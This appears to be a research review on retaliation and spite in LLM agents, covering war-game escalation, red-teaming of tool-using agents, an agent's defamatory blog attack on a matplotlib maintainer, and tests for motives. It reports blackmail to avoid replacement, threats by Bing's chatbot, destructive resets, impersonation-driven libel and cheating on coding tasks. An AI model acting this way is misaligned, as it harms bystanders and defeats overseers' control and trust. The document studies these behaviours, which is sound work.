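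When the models de-escalated, they only fought less hard. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting line, which they picked 45 times.

| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
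| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that this result does not show a high rate of retaliation. The model reached tactical nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Its opponents were the same models in both cases, but a deadline made a losing position final. A model that escalates because it is about to lose is trying to win, whatever its opponent has done to it. Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change.

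The scenarios also made concessions look risky. Some tested an alliance in which backing down could set off a series of defections, and the models' private reasoning repeatedly mentions the danger of appearing weak. In one game, Claude wrote that if it backed down, every rival would see that pressure worked. This is deterrence reasoning, although the deterrence mostly failed. Testers who want to know whether a model can concede at all should include a scenario in which conceding is clearly better.

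The 25% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same opponents de-escalated after a conventional move. A similar rate would mean the nuclear threats made no difference, while a much higher rate would mean they made de-escalation less likely.

Payne's software also influenced how long a grudge could last. It let a model's memory of its opponent's past actions fade, except when the opponent had gone far beyond what it had announced. Those betrayals stayed prominent however old they were. The rule imitates human memory, but if a model is still reacting to a betrayal many turns later, the software is part of the cause. Anyone who finds a long-lasting grudge in an agent should check what its memory system keeps and discards.

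Announcements made little difference to how safe a player was. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, it went further than announced in 70% of its actions, and its opponents failed to adapt. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents believed its promises of restraint and attacked. It won none of the four such games it played against other models.

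The games in which each model played itself also differed. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of Gemini reached it on turn 1 and finished on turn 9, while two copies of GPT-5.2 reached it on turn 6 but played all 40 turns. Each model played itself only once, so these games show only that such escalation can happen between copies.

The accidents show why a log needs to record chosen and executed actions separately. The table lists GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out nuclear war in 14% of its games, or two games. In both, it had chosen something less extreme, and the software randomly raised the action to the maximum. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. Payne explains this in the main text, but some of his footnotes still list all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice. An investigator with only the footnotes would wrongly blame the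 model for the escalation.

Earlier war games with language models raised similar worries. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues (2024) found several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Payne also reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models to be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne's own games lasted longer and gave the players reputations to protect, but they had no human players, so we can't tell whether people would have conceded more in the same position.

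### Agents with email, memory and a shared server

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents with real tools rather than in simulated stories, where an author decides what can happen. They invited twenty researchers to provoke the agents for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging, files and scheduled tasks. They had their own email accounts, could run commands on their own virtual machines, and shared servers on the chat service Discord with researchers and other agents. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

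Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their cases show what can happen but not how often. Several look like retaliation at first glance, but none clearly is, which makes them good practice for investigators.

In one case, described as a disproportionate response, a researcher asked Ash, someone else's agent, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then let slip that a secret existed. The researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and mentioned that it could reset the whole email account. She asked it to go ahead. Ash called this the "nuclear" option and asked again, and she confirmed twice. It then wiped its own local mail set-up and reported that the email account had been reset. But the message was still in the online mailbox, Ash could no longer use its email, and its owner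 had to reinstall the software.

The damage was out of proportion to the purpose, but Ash had no grievance against its owner. It was obeying a stranger and did not understand what the reset would do. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is closer to malfunction, with some misuse, than to misalignment.

The next day, Ash's owner asked it to post a summary of what had happened, and it wrote a long account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. An agent outside the laboratory then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. This is the nearest thing in the study to third-party punishment, but the accusation was mistaken, since the researcher had given Ash the password herself.

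Two other cases show how easily someone can give an agent a false offence to punish. In one, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and he later added a table of banned members with invented offences, such as violence. When he asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed the members from the server.

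In the libel case, a researcher changed her display name to that of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see its earlier suspicions of impostors. She told Ash that a man with an invented name was trying to harm the owner and all Jews, and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its contacts, and several asked about the message within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook but couldn't, because its account had been suspended for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

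The private channel shows that Ash was following what it took to be its owner's orders. Someone who read only its emails would see an agent campaigning against a man it had condemned. Investigators who start from the harmful message therefore have to work backwards through every channel the agent could read.

In another case, Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected each offer and demanded more, until Ash had deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. It refused to erase its memory file completely. When its owner told it to kick out anyone who wanted it gone, it answered only that it would stay. Ash conceded too much and did not retaliate, even though it had been provoked and had both the means and its owner's permission.

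The two agents running Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to retaliation. A researcher had asked both to move a file to probe their defences. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they discussed it, Doug warned Mira that the request was a manipulation, and Mira said it would stop accepting such requests from the researcher. The agents withdrew cooperation from the researcher because of what she had done, which meets the definition of retaliation, but their purpose was clearly protective and they refused only the kind of request that had caused the problem.

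### From threats in a chat window to an attack in public

Deployed models were already making threats in February 2023, when early users of the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine published conversations in which it turned hostile. It told a student who had published its confidential instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. The chatbot could search the web and write replies, but it had no means of carrying out a threat. Three years later, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had a blog and a GitHub account, and its owner hardly monitored it.

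On Tuesday 10 February 2026 the agent proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. A cached copy of the discussion at Longterm Wiki shows that the change replaced one array function with another. It answered a request that the project had labelled as a good first issue, according to Willison (2026) in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, dates the closure to Wednesday 11 February and says Shambaugh closed it because the task was meant for human newcomers. The project also required a human who understood the code to stand behind any new contribution.

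The agent then published a blog post dated 11 February that accused Shambaugh by name of "gatekeeping", and linked to it in the matplotlib discussion. The AI Incident Database reproduces long passages of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh's first account of the incident. According to this account, the agent claimed that he had rejected the code out of insecurity, to protect his "little fiefdom". It researched his contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, searched the web for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. In another post it listed what it had learned, including the advice to "fight back" against discrimination.

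By 12 February the agent had apologised. Mossdorf describes a post in which it announced a truce, admitted crossing a line, and promised to read project guidelines and to discuss the work rather than the people. The attack post stayed online, and the agent continued to offer code to other projects.

On 13 February, Ars Technica published an article about the incident that attributed false quotations to Shambaugh. Its *Editor's Note* (2026), dated 15 February, retracted the article and admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations. 404 Media also reported the withdrawal, and according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, Ars Technica later dismissed the reporter. Shambaugh's own posts are the safe source for his words. A milder problem affects the English version of Mossdorf's article, a machine-assisted translation from German whose quotations have passed through two languages. For example,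 the agent's slogan, which Willison quotes as "Judge the code, not the coder", ends with "not the programmer" in the translation.

### What the operator disclosed

Shambaugh first looked for evidence of who was in control. His Shamblog series about the case, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reconstructs the agent's GitHub activity, which continued without a break for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The attack post came eight hours in. A program was almost certainly producing the activity, since no person works like that, but someone could still have sent it an instruction along the way.

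About six days after the attack, the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. By the operator's account, reproduced on The Shamblog, they had set up the agent on OpenClaw as a kind of social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine and switched between models from several companies. The operator had told it to blog often about its work and to document its dealings on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond itself and not to ask.

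The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went out, and said their only reaction to the bad publicity was a message telling the agent to be more professional. One sentence in the account reads, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences are denials, so it is probably missing a "not". An investigator should ask for a written correction before relying on either reading.

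The operator also shared SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI bully it, and not to stand down when it was right. Other instructions were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. The file did not mention revenge or reputational attacks. It included an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written that line itself.

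Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it posing as an AI. The evidence for autonomy is that the agent wrote two posts of about a thousand words too quickly for a person to have researched them, used a style unlike the operator's, and attacked nobody else. The evidence against it is that the operator is anonymous, may have invented the account or the file, and could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours. Willison thought the behaviour plausible for such an agent but noted that it would be easy to prompt one into it. The odds are a victim's careful judgment rather than a measurement, and activity logs from the operator's machine could have changed them considerably. Those logs were probably gone by 21 February. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is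 This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the agent had ceased activity and that the operator was deleting its virtual machine.

### A checklist for investigators

Four questions help classify an incident like this one. They work best in order, because if an operator told the agent to attack, the agent's own motive is much less interesting.

| Question | Evidence to collect | The matplotlib case |
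|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Operator's messages, task description, instructions from third parties | The operator set the goal of fixing scientific software. Whether anyone ordered the attack remains unproven but seems unlikely. |
| What does the prompt say? | Every version of the prompt, personality file and memory, with dates | It encouraged defiance and frequent blogging. The edit history is missing. |
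| Did the harm serve the task? | What the agent could gain, any demand it made, its stated reasons | Possibly, as pressure to reopen the proposal. It was a poor way to win over a maintainer. |
| Did the harm stop when it ceased to be useful? | Actions after success, failure, criticism or correction | The agent apologised within about a day and attacked nobody else, but left the post online. |

The answer to the third question depends on what the agent was trying to achieve with the post. Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and the comment that linked to it did ask him to judge the code on its merits. Unlike the target of the blackmail message, though, Shambaugh could not avoid the harm by giving in, because the agent had already published the accusations. The advice to fight back, and a remark in the same list that blog posts permanently document bad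 behaviour, suggest a wish to punish or deter, but they could equally be phrases the model learned from human disputes about discrimination.

The apology is also hard to interpret. An agent that valued hurting Shambaugh for its own sake would have had little reason to stop after a day, but this agent may have stopped because its operator told it to be more professional. The operator did not say whether that message came before the apology.

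If the agent acted alone, this was retaliation, since it harmed Shambaugh because he had rejected its work. The evidence for vengefulness is weak, and a personality file that encouraged defiance explains much of the behaviour. The case isn't evidence for or against any particular model, because nobody has established which one wrote the post. It also doesn't show how common such attacks are. Shambaugh says people had installed OpenClaw on hundreds of thousands of computers. A rejected agent that didn't retaliate would not have made the news.

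An investigator can learn more by replaying the incident, giving the published personality file to several models in a sealed copy of the project and having a scripted maintainer respond to their proposals. In some runs the maintainer rejects the proposal because the task is for humans, in others because the code is too slow, and in others he accepts it. Half of the runs should leave out the file's line about not standing down. If attack posts appear only with that line, the fix is to change the file. If they appear without it, and only when the maintainer rejects the agent for being an AI, the models themselves tend to retaliate against that kind of rejection.

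## Telling revenge and spite from deterrence

Replaying an incident can show when an agent attacks, but not why. The same harmful act can be an attempt at deterrence, or it can come from vengefulness or general spite. The agent may instead be imitating a character who would take revenge, perhaps because the prompt reads like a revenge story. Or it may have misread the task and not know that it is hurting anyone.

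The remedy depends on why the agent retaliated. An operator can stop an agent from punishing for deterrence by giving it a better way to prevent harm, but a vengeful agent would still want to hurt the wrongdoer. If the agent misread the task, clearer instructions may be enough.

Misreading the rules is the easiest explanation to rule out. Researchers can quiz the agent on the rules, as Crockett and colleagues did with their punishers, preferably in a separate copy of the conversation so that the questions don't affect its choice. If the agent fails the quiz, its choices are weak evidence of its motives.

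### Five tests for a motive

It is best to start by removing future dealings and any audience, as in the cheated trader's secrecy test. The agent meets the wrongdoer once, and neither he nor anyone else learns of the punishment. An agent that still gives something up to impose a small punishment has little to gain from deterrence. It also helps to hide the punishment from the wrongdoer and from onlookers in separate tests, since a deterrer may want to reform the wrongdoer or warn the onlookers. People care about warning others. According to the review *Punishment*, players in one helping game spent more on punishing when future partners would hear about it, and people cooperated more with partners who had a reputation for punishing.

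*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) already includes wording that could be used for this test. One agent, the manager, can punish or reward the others. In one version everybody sees what the manager did and why, and in another only the target does. In an anonymous version the target learns only that it has lost tokens. Unlike the trustee in Crockett and colleagues' game, the target could still guess who was responsible, because only the manager can punish.

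Removing future interaction is a useful test only if the agent takes the change into account. Teo found that Qwen 2.5 models cooperated more in an open-ended game than in one of fixed length, but did not defect even when the prompt pointed out the last round. Such a model might well punish in the last round too, and a tester could mistake its inattention for vengefulness. As a control, the tester can remove future interaction from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If the agent cooperates as often as before, it may be ignoring the future, and the test can't detect deterrence.

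Removing the audience is harder with an agent than with a person, because an agent may expect its developers to read the log. *Does suffering suffice?* raises the possibility that people keep punishing in secret out of habit, because they are used to protecting their reputation. A model that learned from people's writing could copy this habit without valuing anyone's loss.

The next step is to raise the number of points the agent must give up to punish. Suppose the agent values each point the wrongdoer loses at s points of its own, and expects the punishment to bring it D points through better behaviour later. It will then give up at most sh + D points to remove h points from the wrongdoer. In a secret one-shot game D is zero, so s is the most the agent will give up divided by h. If it gives up at most 3 points to remove 10, s is 0.3. If it gives up as many as 4.8 points when the game is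 open and repeated, the extra 1.8 is the gain it expects from deterrence. An agent that punishes no matter how many points it must give up is probably following a rule or hasn't understood what it is losing.

Offering the agent compensation before it can punish shows whether it is trying to recover its loss or to make the wrongdoer suffer. If the tester covers the loss from a separate fund, the wrongdoer keeps his gain, and an agent that aims to deter still has a reason to punish him. If the wrongdoer repays everything and a little more, he has not profited from cheating, so an agent that still punishes him in secret looks vengeful. A sharper version lets the agent spend its points either on recovering its loss or on causing the wrongdoer an equal one. Ufeoshi and colleagues found that copies of Mistral Large 3 that had been cheated nearly always defected even after compensation, but this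 result can't replace the test because defecting also helped the copy's own score.

Giving an agent a chance to harm an innocent party distinguishes vengefulness from general spite. A spiteful agent will harm the innocent party about as readily as it punishes a wrongdoer, while a vengeful one won't. The test should include an innocent party connected to the wrongdoer, such as a colleague at the same firm, because an agent may bear a grudge against a whole group. According to *Punishment*, someone who punishes as a warning to others should care less about whether the target is guilty than about whether onlookers believe the target is guilty. An agent that harms an innocent party whom everyone thinks guilty may therefore still be trying to deter others.

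Finally, the tester checks whether the agent matches the punishment to the wrong. Suppose a cheat gains 12 points each time. If he always gets caught, a fine of 12 points removes his profit, but if he gets caught one time in three, the fine has to be 36. A deterrer should raise the fine as detection becomes less likely, whereas a vengeful agent should match it to the wrong. Jackson, Choi and Gelfand found in their review that people mostly match it to the wrong. This test needs a punishment that the agent can adjust.

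| Test | Deterrence | Vengefulness | General spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No future, no audience | Stops punishing | Continues | Continues |
| Higher price | Pays up to the expected future benefit | Pays up to what the wrongdoer's loss is worth to it | Pays up to what anyone's loss is worth to it |
| Wrongdoer has repaid more than he took | Mostly stops | May continue | Continues |
| Innocent party | Spares, unless onlookers think the party guilty | Spares | Harms |
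| Size of harm | Depends on the gain and the chance of detection | Depends on the wrong | As much as it can afford |

The table has no row for imitation because imitation could produce any of these patterns. Researchers can detect it by changing the persona and the setting. An agent that takes revenge only when the prompt casts it as a proud knight is playing a part, but one that takes revenge in every role is vengeful for practical purposes, regardless of where it learned the behavior.

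### How much spite a punishment requires

We can apply the price test to published games. Suppose an agent values its own points minus s times the other player's. Giving up c points to remove h of the other player's changes that value by sh − c, so the agent does it when s exceeds c/h.

| Choice | Gives up | Removes | Pays if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing in Li and Shirado's games | 6 | 30 | 0.20 |
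| Refusing 20 points out of 100 in an ultimatum game | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Punishing in Herrmann and colleagues' public-goods game | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Secret punishment in Crockett and colleagues' game | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Punishing a 16:14 split at the top price in Liu and colleagues' game | 9 | 16 | 0.56 |
| Punishing instead of defecting in Dreber and colleagues' game | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The last row shows why c and h have to be measured against the player's next-best option. Dreber and colleagues' players lost 1 point when they punished and took 4 from the other player. Defecting instead would have gained them 1 point and taken 1 from the other player. Compared with defecting, punishing therefore left them 2 points worse off and the other player 3 points worse off.

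In Liu and colleagues' game, an onlooker could wipe out the splitter's earnings at a price of 0 to 9 points. A generally spiteful onlooker with s = 0.3 would pay up to 4.5 points to destroy a share of 15, 4.8 to destroy 16 and 6 to destroy 20. Over the ten whole-number prices, it would therefore punish a 15:15 or 16:14 split half the time and a 20:10 split 70% of the time. A vengeful onlooker would leave the fair 15:15 split alone and start punishing at 16:14. A deterrer who cares only about its own points would punish nobody, because every round involves new strangers.

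The four models that Liu and colleagues tested accepted the fair split and punished the 16:14 split at a high rate. This pattern fits vengefulness and is hard to reconcile with general spite, but it doesn't establish vengefulness because there are other possible explanations. An onlooker might punish the splitter to teach him to treat the next person better, and Liu and colleagues did not hide the punishment from him. Each agent also had a persona based on a real participant, so it may have been portraying someone who punishes unfairness.

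Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned a rule, "punish unfairness", and apply it with little regard to circumstances. The models' weak response to price fits this, but an agent with s above 0.56 would also pay every price on offer. Telling a learned rule from a high s would take prices well above 9 points, including some higher than the splitter's whole share. In Li and Shirado's ultimatum test, DeepSeek-R1's average minimum offer of about 22 points implies an s of about 0.28. An agent with that s would pay no more than 4.5 points to punish a 16:14 split, but Liu and colleagues report that their models leaned towards punishing even when the price was high and the unfairness slight. No single s seems to fit both results, although personas and questions about emotion may account for some of the difference.

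### A test of proportionate punishment

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) was an early attempt to test directly whether models match punishment to the wrong. In each scenario, one person had broken an agreement or harmed another without justification, and someone could punish them. In one, a ruler decides what to do about a knight who has broken his oath. The model chose between a lenient, a proportionate and a harsh punishment. Crowdworkers wrote 99 scenarios, of which the researchers kept 94 after editing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote another 400, of which reviewers accepted 294.

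Among the GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, larger ones were more likely to choose the proportionate punishment. Models without that training showed little change with size. But when text-davinci-003 acted as an adviser in open conversation, it recommended the lenient punishment in seven of nine answers (three scenarios, each run three times). The format may therefore affect the result as much as any preference about punishment does.

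Chan and colleagues also varied whether the two parties would meet again, and found no significant difference in any of their games. Deterrence may have played no part in the choices, or the models may have ignored the prospect of meeting again.

The scenarios are a weak point. When the researchers rechecked a sample of 20 machine-written punishment scenarios, they found that reviewers had wrongly accepted 30%. Half of the reviewers' errors were about whether a punishment was lenient. Punishers also gave up nothing to punish, so the game shows which punishments models consider fitting, not what they would give up to impose them. The models are long out of date, but a tester could reuse the design by making punishers give something up and varying the chance that the offender gets caught.

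### Envy when nobody has done wrong

A test for general spite must involve another party that has not harmed the model. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) comes close with a game meant to measure envy in eight models. A model chose one of four options, each of which gave points to itself and to another model. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the other model had supposedly chosen.

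The table gives the payoffs in the three versions, with the model's own points first. The lower rows, calculated with the formula above, show how large s must be before each option becomes the best.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| Option B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Option C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| Option D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |
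| B beats A if s exceeds | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| C is best if s exceeds | Never the single best | 0.67 | 1 |
| D is best if s exceeds | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

An agent that only maximizes its points always picks A, but the models mostly didn't. The last column below comes from a separate questionnaire in which models rated, from 1 to 7, how much it bothered them when another model did better.

| Model | Choices in the points game | Self-rated envy |
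|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Most envious; moved to options that hurt the other model at its own expense | Moderate |
| Qwen3-30B | In one example, switched from A to C after an aggressive move by the other model | Moderate |
| GPT-5 mini | Switched options, weighing its own points against its lead | 6.3–6.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Much the same as GPT-5 mini | 5.3–6.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | B throughout versions 1 and 2 | 4.9–5.6 (Claude Haiku) |
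| DeepSeek-V3 | B throughout versions 1 and 2 | Moderate |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Usually B; lowest envy scores | 4.7–6.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | Put its own points first | 6.1–6.5 |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues regard Mistral's preference for B as cooperative but suspect that Claude and DeepSeek, which made the same choice, were hiding a competitive motive behind ethical language. In version 1, a model that chooses B loses 1 point and the other model loses 5, so their combined total falls from 12 to 6. Mild spite would produce this choice, whatever reason the model gives. The paper also describes one of its three scores as a measure of self-interest, but that score rises as a model gives up its own points.

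Llama may simply have been trying to win, which would look like general spite in this game. The prompt presented the game as a 100-point evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind. A model playing only to win should maximize its lead in points, which amounts to s = 1. In version 2 it should then choose D, losing 1 point while the other model loses 6. Repeating the game with the same payoffs but without the evaluation framing or running score would test this.

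At least one choice rests on a misreading. In a printed example, DeepSeek matched the other model's choice of D because it calculated that this would leave the other model 1 point ahead. DeepSeek would actually lose 3 points and the other model 4, leaving DeepSeek ahead. The Qwen example is closer to revenge, because Qwen responded to the other model's aggressive move by giving up 4 points to make it lose 8, but this is a single transcript.

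### Steering anger inside a model

Games show what a model chooses but not why. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the causes of its choices. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. In these activations they found a pattern typical of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. A common way to find the pattern for anger, for example, is to average the activations over the stories about anger and subtract the average over other stories, which removes what all the stories have in common.

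Vectors found this way might reflect only the vocabulary of the stories. To check, the researchers tested them on a large collection of other documents, and each vector was most active on passages about the matching emotion. They also changed only the dose in a prompt about taking a painkiller. As the dose became dangerous, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and activation of the "calm" vector fell.

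A researcher steers the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations as it runs. A larger multiple has a stronger effect, and a negative one suppresses the pattern. The researcher can then compare the model's behaviour with and without steering on the same prompt.

Anthropic tested emotion steering in a blackmail scenario, where a model learns that a manager is having an affair and is about to have the model replaced. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does. Steering towards desperation or moderately towards anger raised the rate, and steering towards calm lowered it. When steered strongly towards anger, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

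Moderate anger produced coercion, which could still save the model from replacement. Strong anger produced harm that gained it nothing, as a vengeful agent would. But the model may instead have stopped reasoning well, since strong steering can damage general abilities, or it may have been imitating fiction, where furious characters often expose secrets without thinking of the consequences. More controls are needed to distinguish these explanations. One would apply the same steering when someone else is replacing the model and the manager with the affair has nothing to do with it. If the model exposes him anyway, anger is causing indiscriminate harm rather than revenge. Another would add a random pattern of the same size, to measure how much of the change comes from the disturbance itself.

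Steering pushes a pattern far beyond its usual strength, so it can show that the pattern is able to cause blackmail without showing that it does so in ordinary runs. For desperation, there is also some evidence from unsteered runs, where the "desperate" vector rose as the model decided to blackmail. The evidence for anger comes only from steering. Anthropic also found that the vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to what the model is about to write, not a lasting mood. A grudge that lasted for days would therefore probably have to come from the conversation or a memory file.

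The other objection is that the vectors are not comparable to human emotions. Anthropic calls them "functional emotions" because they affect behaviour, and makes no claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even this comparison. It argues that human emotions vary in their neural signatures, whereas Claude's patterns are consistent and distinct. It also argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's patterns change its output without doing so. For a tester, though, the practical question is whether an angry-seeming state makes harm more likely, which does not depend on whether the model feels it.

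### What agents say about their motives

A model's explanation of why it punished may be unreliable, though it is much easier to get than evidence from behavior. Most models will explain a decision, and reasoning models write a chain of thought before they make one. But people are poor judges of their own motives for punishing, as Crockett and colleagues' questionnaire showed, and a model trained on their explanations has likely learned to give socially acceptable reasons too.

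The evidence on models is similar. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had pairs of agents decide together how much risk to take, then divide the credit or blame for the result. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome showed less self-serving bias in dividing credit and blame (a correlation of −0.25). In the agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents' judgments of responsibility were largely unrelated to how they compromised, and warn against relying on self-reports for oversight. They tested only Llama 3.3 70B, and asked about credit and blame, not revenge, so the result is a reason for caution about agents' reports of vengeful motives but doesn't measure how accurate those reports are.

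The *neuralFOMO* results show a similar gap between how models describe themselves and how they play. Grok 3 mini rated itself among the most envious models but put its own points first, while Llama rated itself moderately envious and did the most damage. Gemini 2.0 Flash called being outperformed by "a lesser model" infuriating, yet its play was calculated. Ramamoorthy and colleagues do see a match between Llama's play and its answers to a workplace questionnaire, but their statistic compares the pattern of Llama's answers with people's and doesn't measure how threatened Llama said it was.

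Emotion ratings have the same problem. All of Liu and colleagues' models except GPT-3.5 gave more positive ratings after punishing than after letting the split stand. On a scale from −100 to 100, this difference was 51 points larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for people. A vengeful agent would report satisfaction after punishing, but so would a model that had learned how people describe punishing a cheat. GPT-3.5 gave negative ratings even to equal splits, though its punishments rose sharply only when the split became uneven.

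Chains of thought deserve a little more weight because a model writes them before it decides. R1's contained slightly more words about emotion than people's explanations did, but the prompts had asked about emotion. A chain of thought can also leave out what drives the decision. In a different experiment, Anthropic steered Claude towards desperation while it worked on impossible coding tasks, and it cheated more often, but in some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A mention of revenge in a chain of thought is therefore a reason to investigate, but its absence is weak evidence that revenge played no part.

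It is most useful to treat an agent's stated reason for punishing as a prediction that it won't punish when the reason doesn't apply. If an agent says it reported a supplier to protect other customers, the tester can run the case again with a supplier who has no other customers and is about to close. If the agent says it wanted its deposit back, the tester can return the deposit first. An agent that still punishes in these cases was probably acting for a different reason.

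## Finding where vengeful behaviour comes from and changing it

If an agent keeps punishing after it no longer has any practical reason to, its developer needs to know where the behaviour came from. The cause could be the pretraining text, the examples and rewards used in post-training, or the agent's current prompt. An operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes, but only someone who can retrain the model can fix the other two causes.

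### Four routes to spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways training could produce a spiteful agent: spite could arise as a commitment device, as a proxy for reward, through imitation of people, or through faulty generalisation.

Spite can work as a commitment device because others give way to an agent that would rather fight than lose. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Suppose both earn 3 points if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, he earns 1 and the other earns 5. A selfish driver who expects the other to drive on will swerve, because 1 is better than 0. But suppose a spiteful driver counts each point the other earns as a loss of s points to himself. Swerving is then worth 1 − 5s to him and crashing is worth 0, so he would rather crash if s is above 0.2. A selfish opponent who knows this will swerve,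 and the spiteful driver earns 5. Training that rewards points would then favour spite, even if nobody intended it.

Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward when developers rank agents against each other. Suppose two agents have 10 and 12 points, and only the leader survives to the next round of training. If the agent with 10 gives up 2 points to remove 6 from its rival, it wins by 8 to 6, although its own score has fallen. An agent that values its rivals' losses for their own sake would do well under this rule. The pressure toward spite should be weaker in large groups, because when one agent gives up points to lower a rival's score, all the others gain on both of them.

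The most obvious way for a language model to become vengeful is by imitation. If the people who supply the examples often retaliate when they gain nothing by it, a model that copies them well may acquire the same motive. The remaining cases come from faulty generalisation, where a model behaves acceptably in training but applies what it learned spitefully in new situations.

### A punishment that training never corrects

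The Center uses GRIM to show how an excessively harsh punishment could survive training. Suppose training produces agents that all play GRIM against one another, with no accidents. No agent defects, because defecting would end cooperation for good, so no agent ever punishes another. Over 20 rounds at 3 points each, every agent earns 60 points. Agents that forgave a defection after one round would also earn 60, so training would not favour the milder punishment. After release, the first lost message that looks like a defection triggers an endless punishment that never occurred in training.

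The Center offers this only as a toy example, but it suggests a remedy. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, a pair of GRIM players scores on average almost 7 points less, out of 60, over 20 rounds than a pair that returns to cooperation straight after each slip. That difference in score lets training favour the forgiving strategy. Developers who train agents on one another should therefore include accidental defections, mistaken accusations and partners who make amends.

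It may also be easier for a network to learn "harm whoever defects" than to learn when a punishment would do any good, which would favour harshness. GPT-4o's use of GRIM is not evidence for this, since the model could have learned the strategy from textbooks.

### What competition between agents teaches

Spite can work as a commitment only if other agents can detect it. The Center cites theoretical work from 2007 in which selection does not favour a concern for others' payoffs, kind or hostile, when nobody can observe it. Language models may be easier to observe than people, because a rival can run the same model many times before dealing with it. Even so, spite would benefit an agent during training only if its opponents adjusted their behaviour to what they knew about the agent.

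Most evidence on competition concerns selfishness rather than spite. *CoopEval* draws on earlier research in which agents that learn independently in one-shot social dilemmas tend to end up defecting. Defecting gives a higher payoff in those games, so a purely selfish agent would learn it too. Telling models to outscore the other player also made most of them defect constantly, but that does not show that they would give up points to hurt anyone. A direct test would train two copies of a model in the same games, one rewarded for its own points and the other for its rank, and then let each give up points to harm a stranger.

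Training with other agents can also produce measured behaviour. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies a method called Advantage Alignment to Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with copies of themselves and with a player that always cooperated, and they defected against a player that always defected. The results are averaged over eight training runs, with 256 games for each. But the two scripted opponents never change their behaviour, so the games don't show whether the agents would forgive a single defection.

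### What models take from human text

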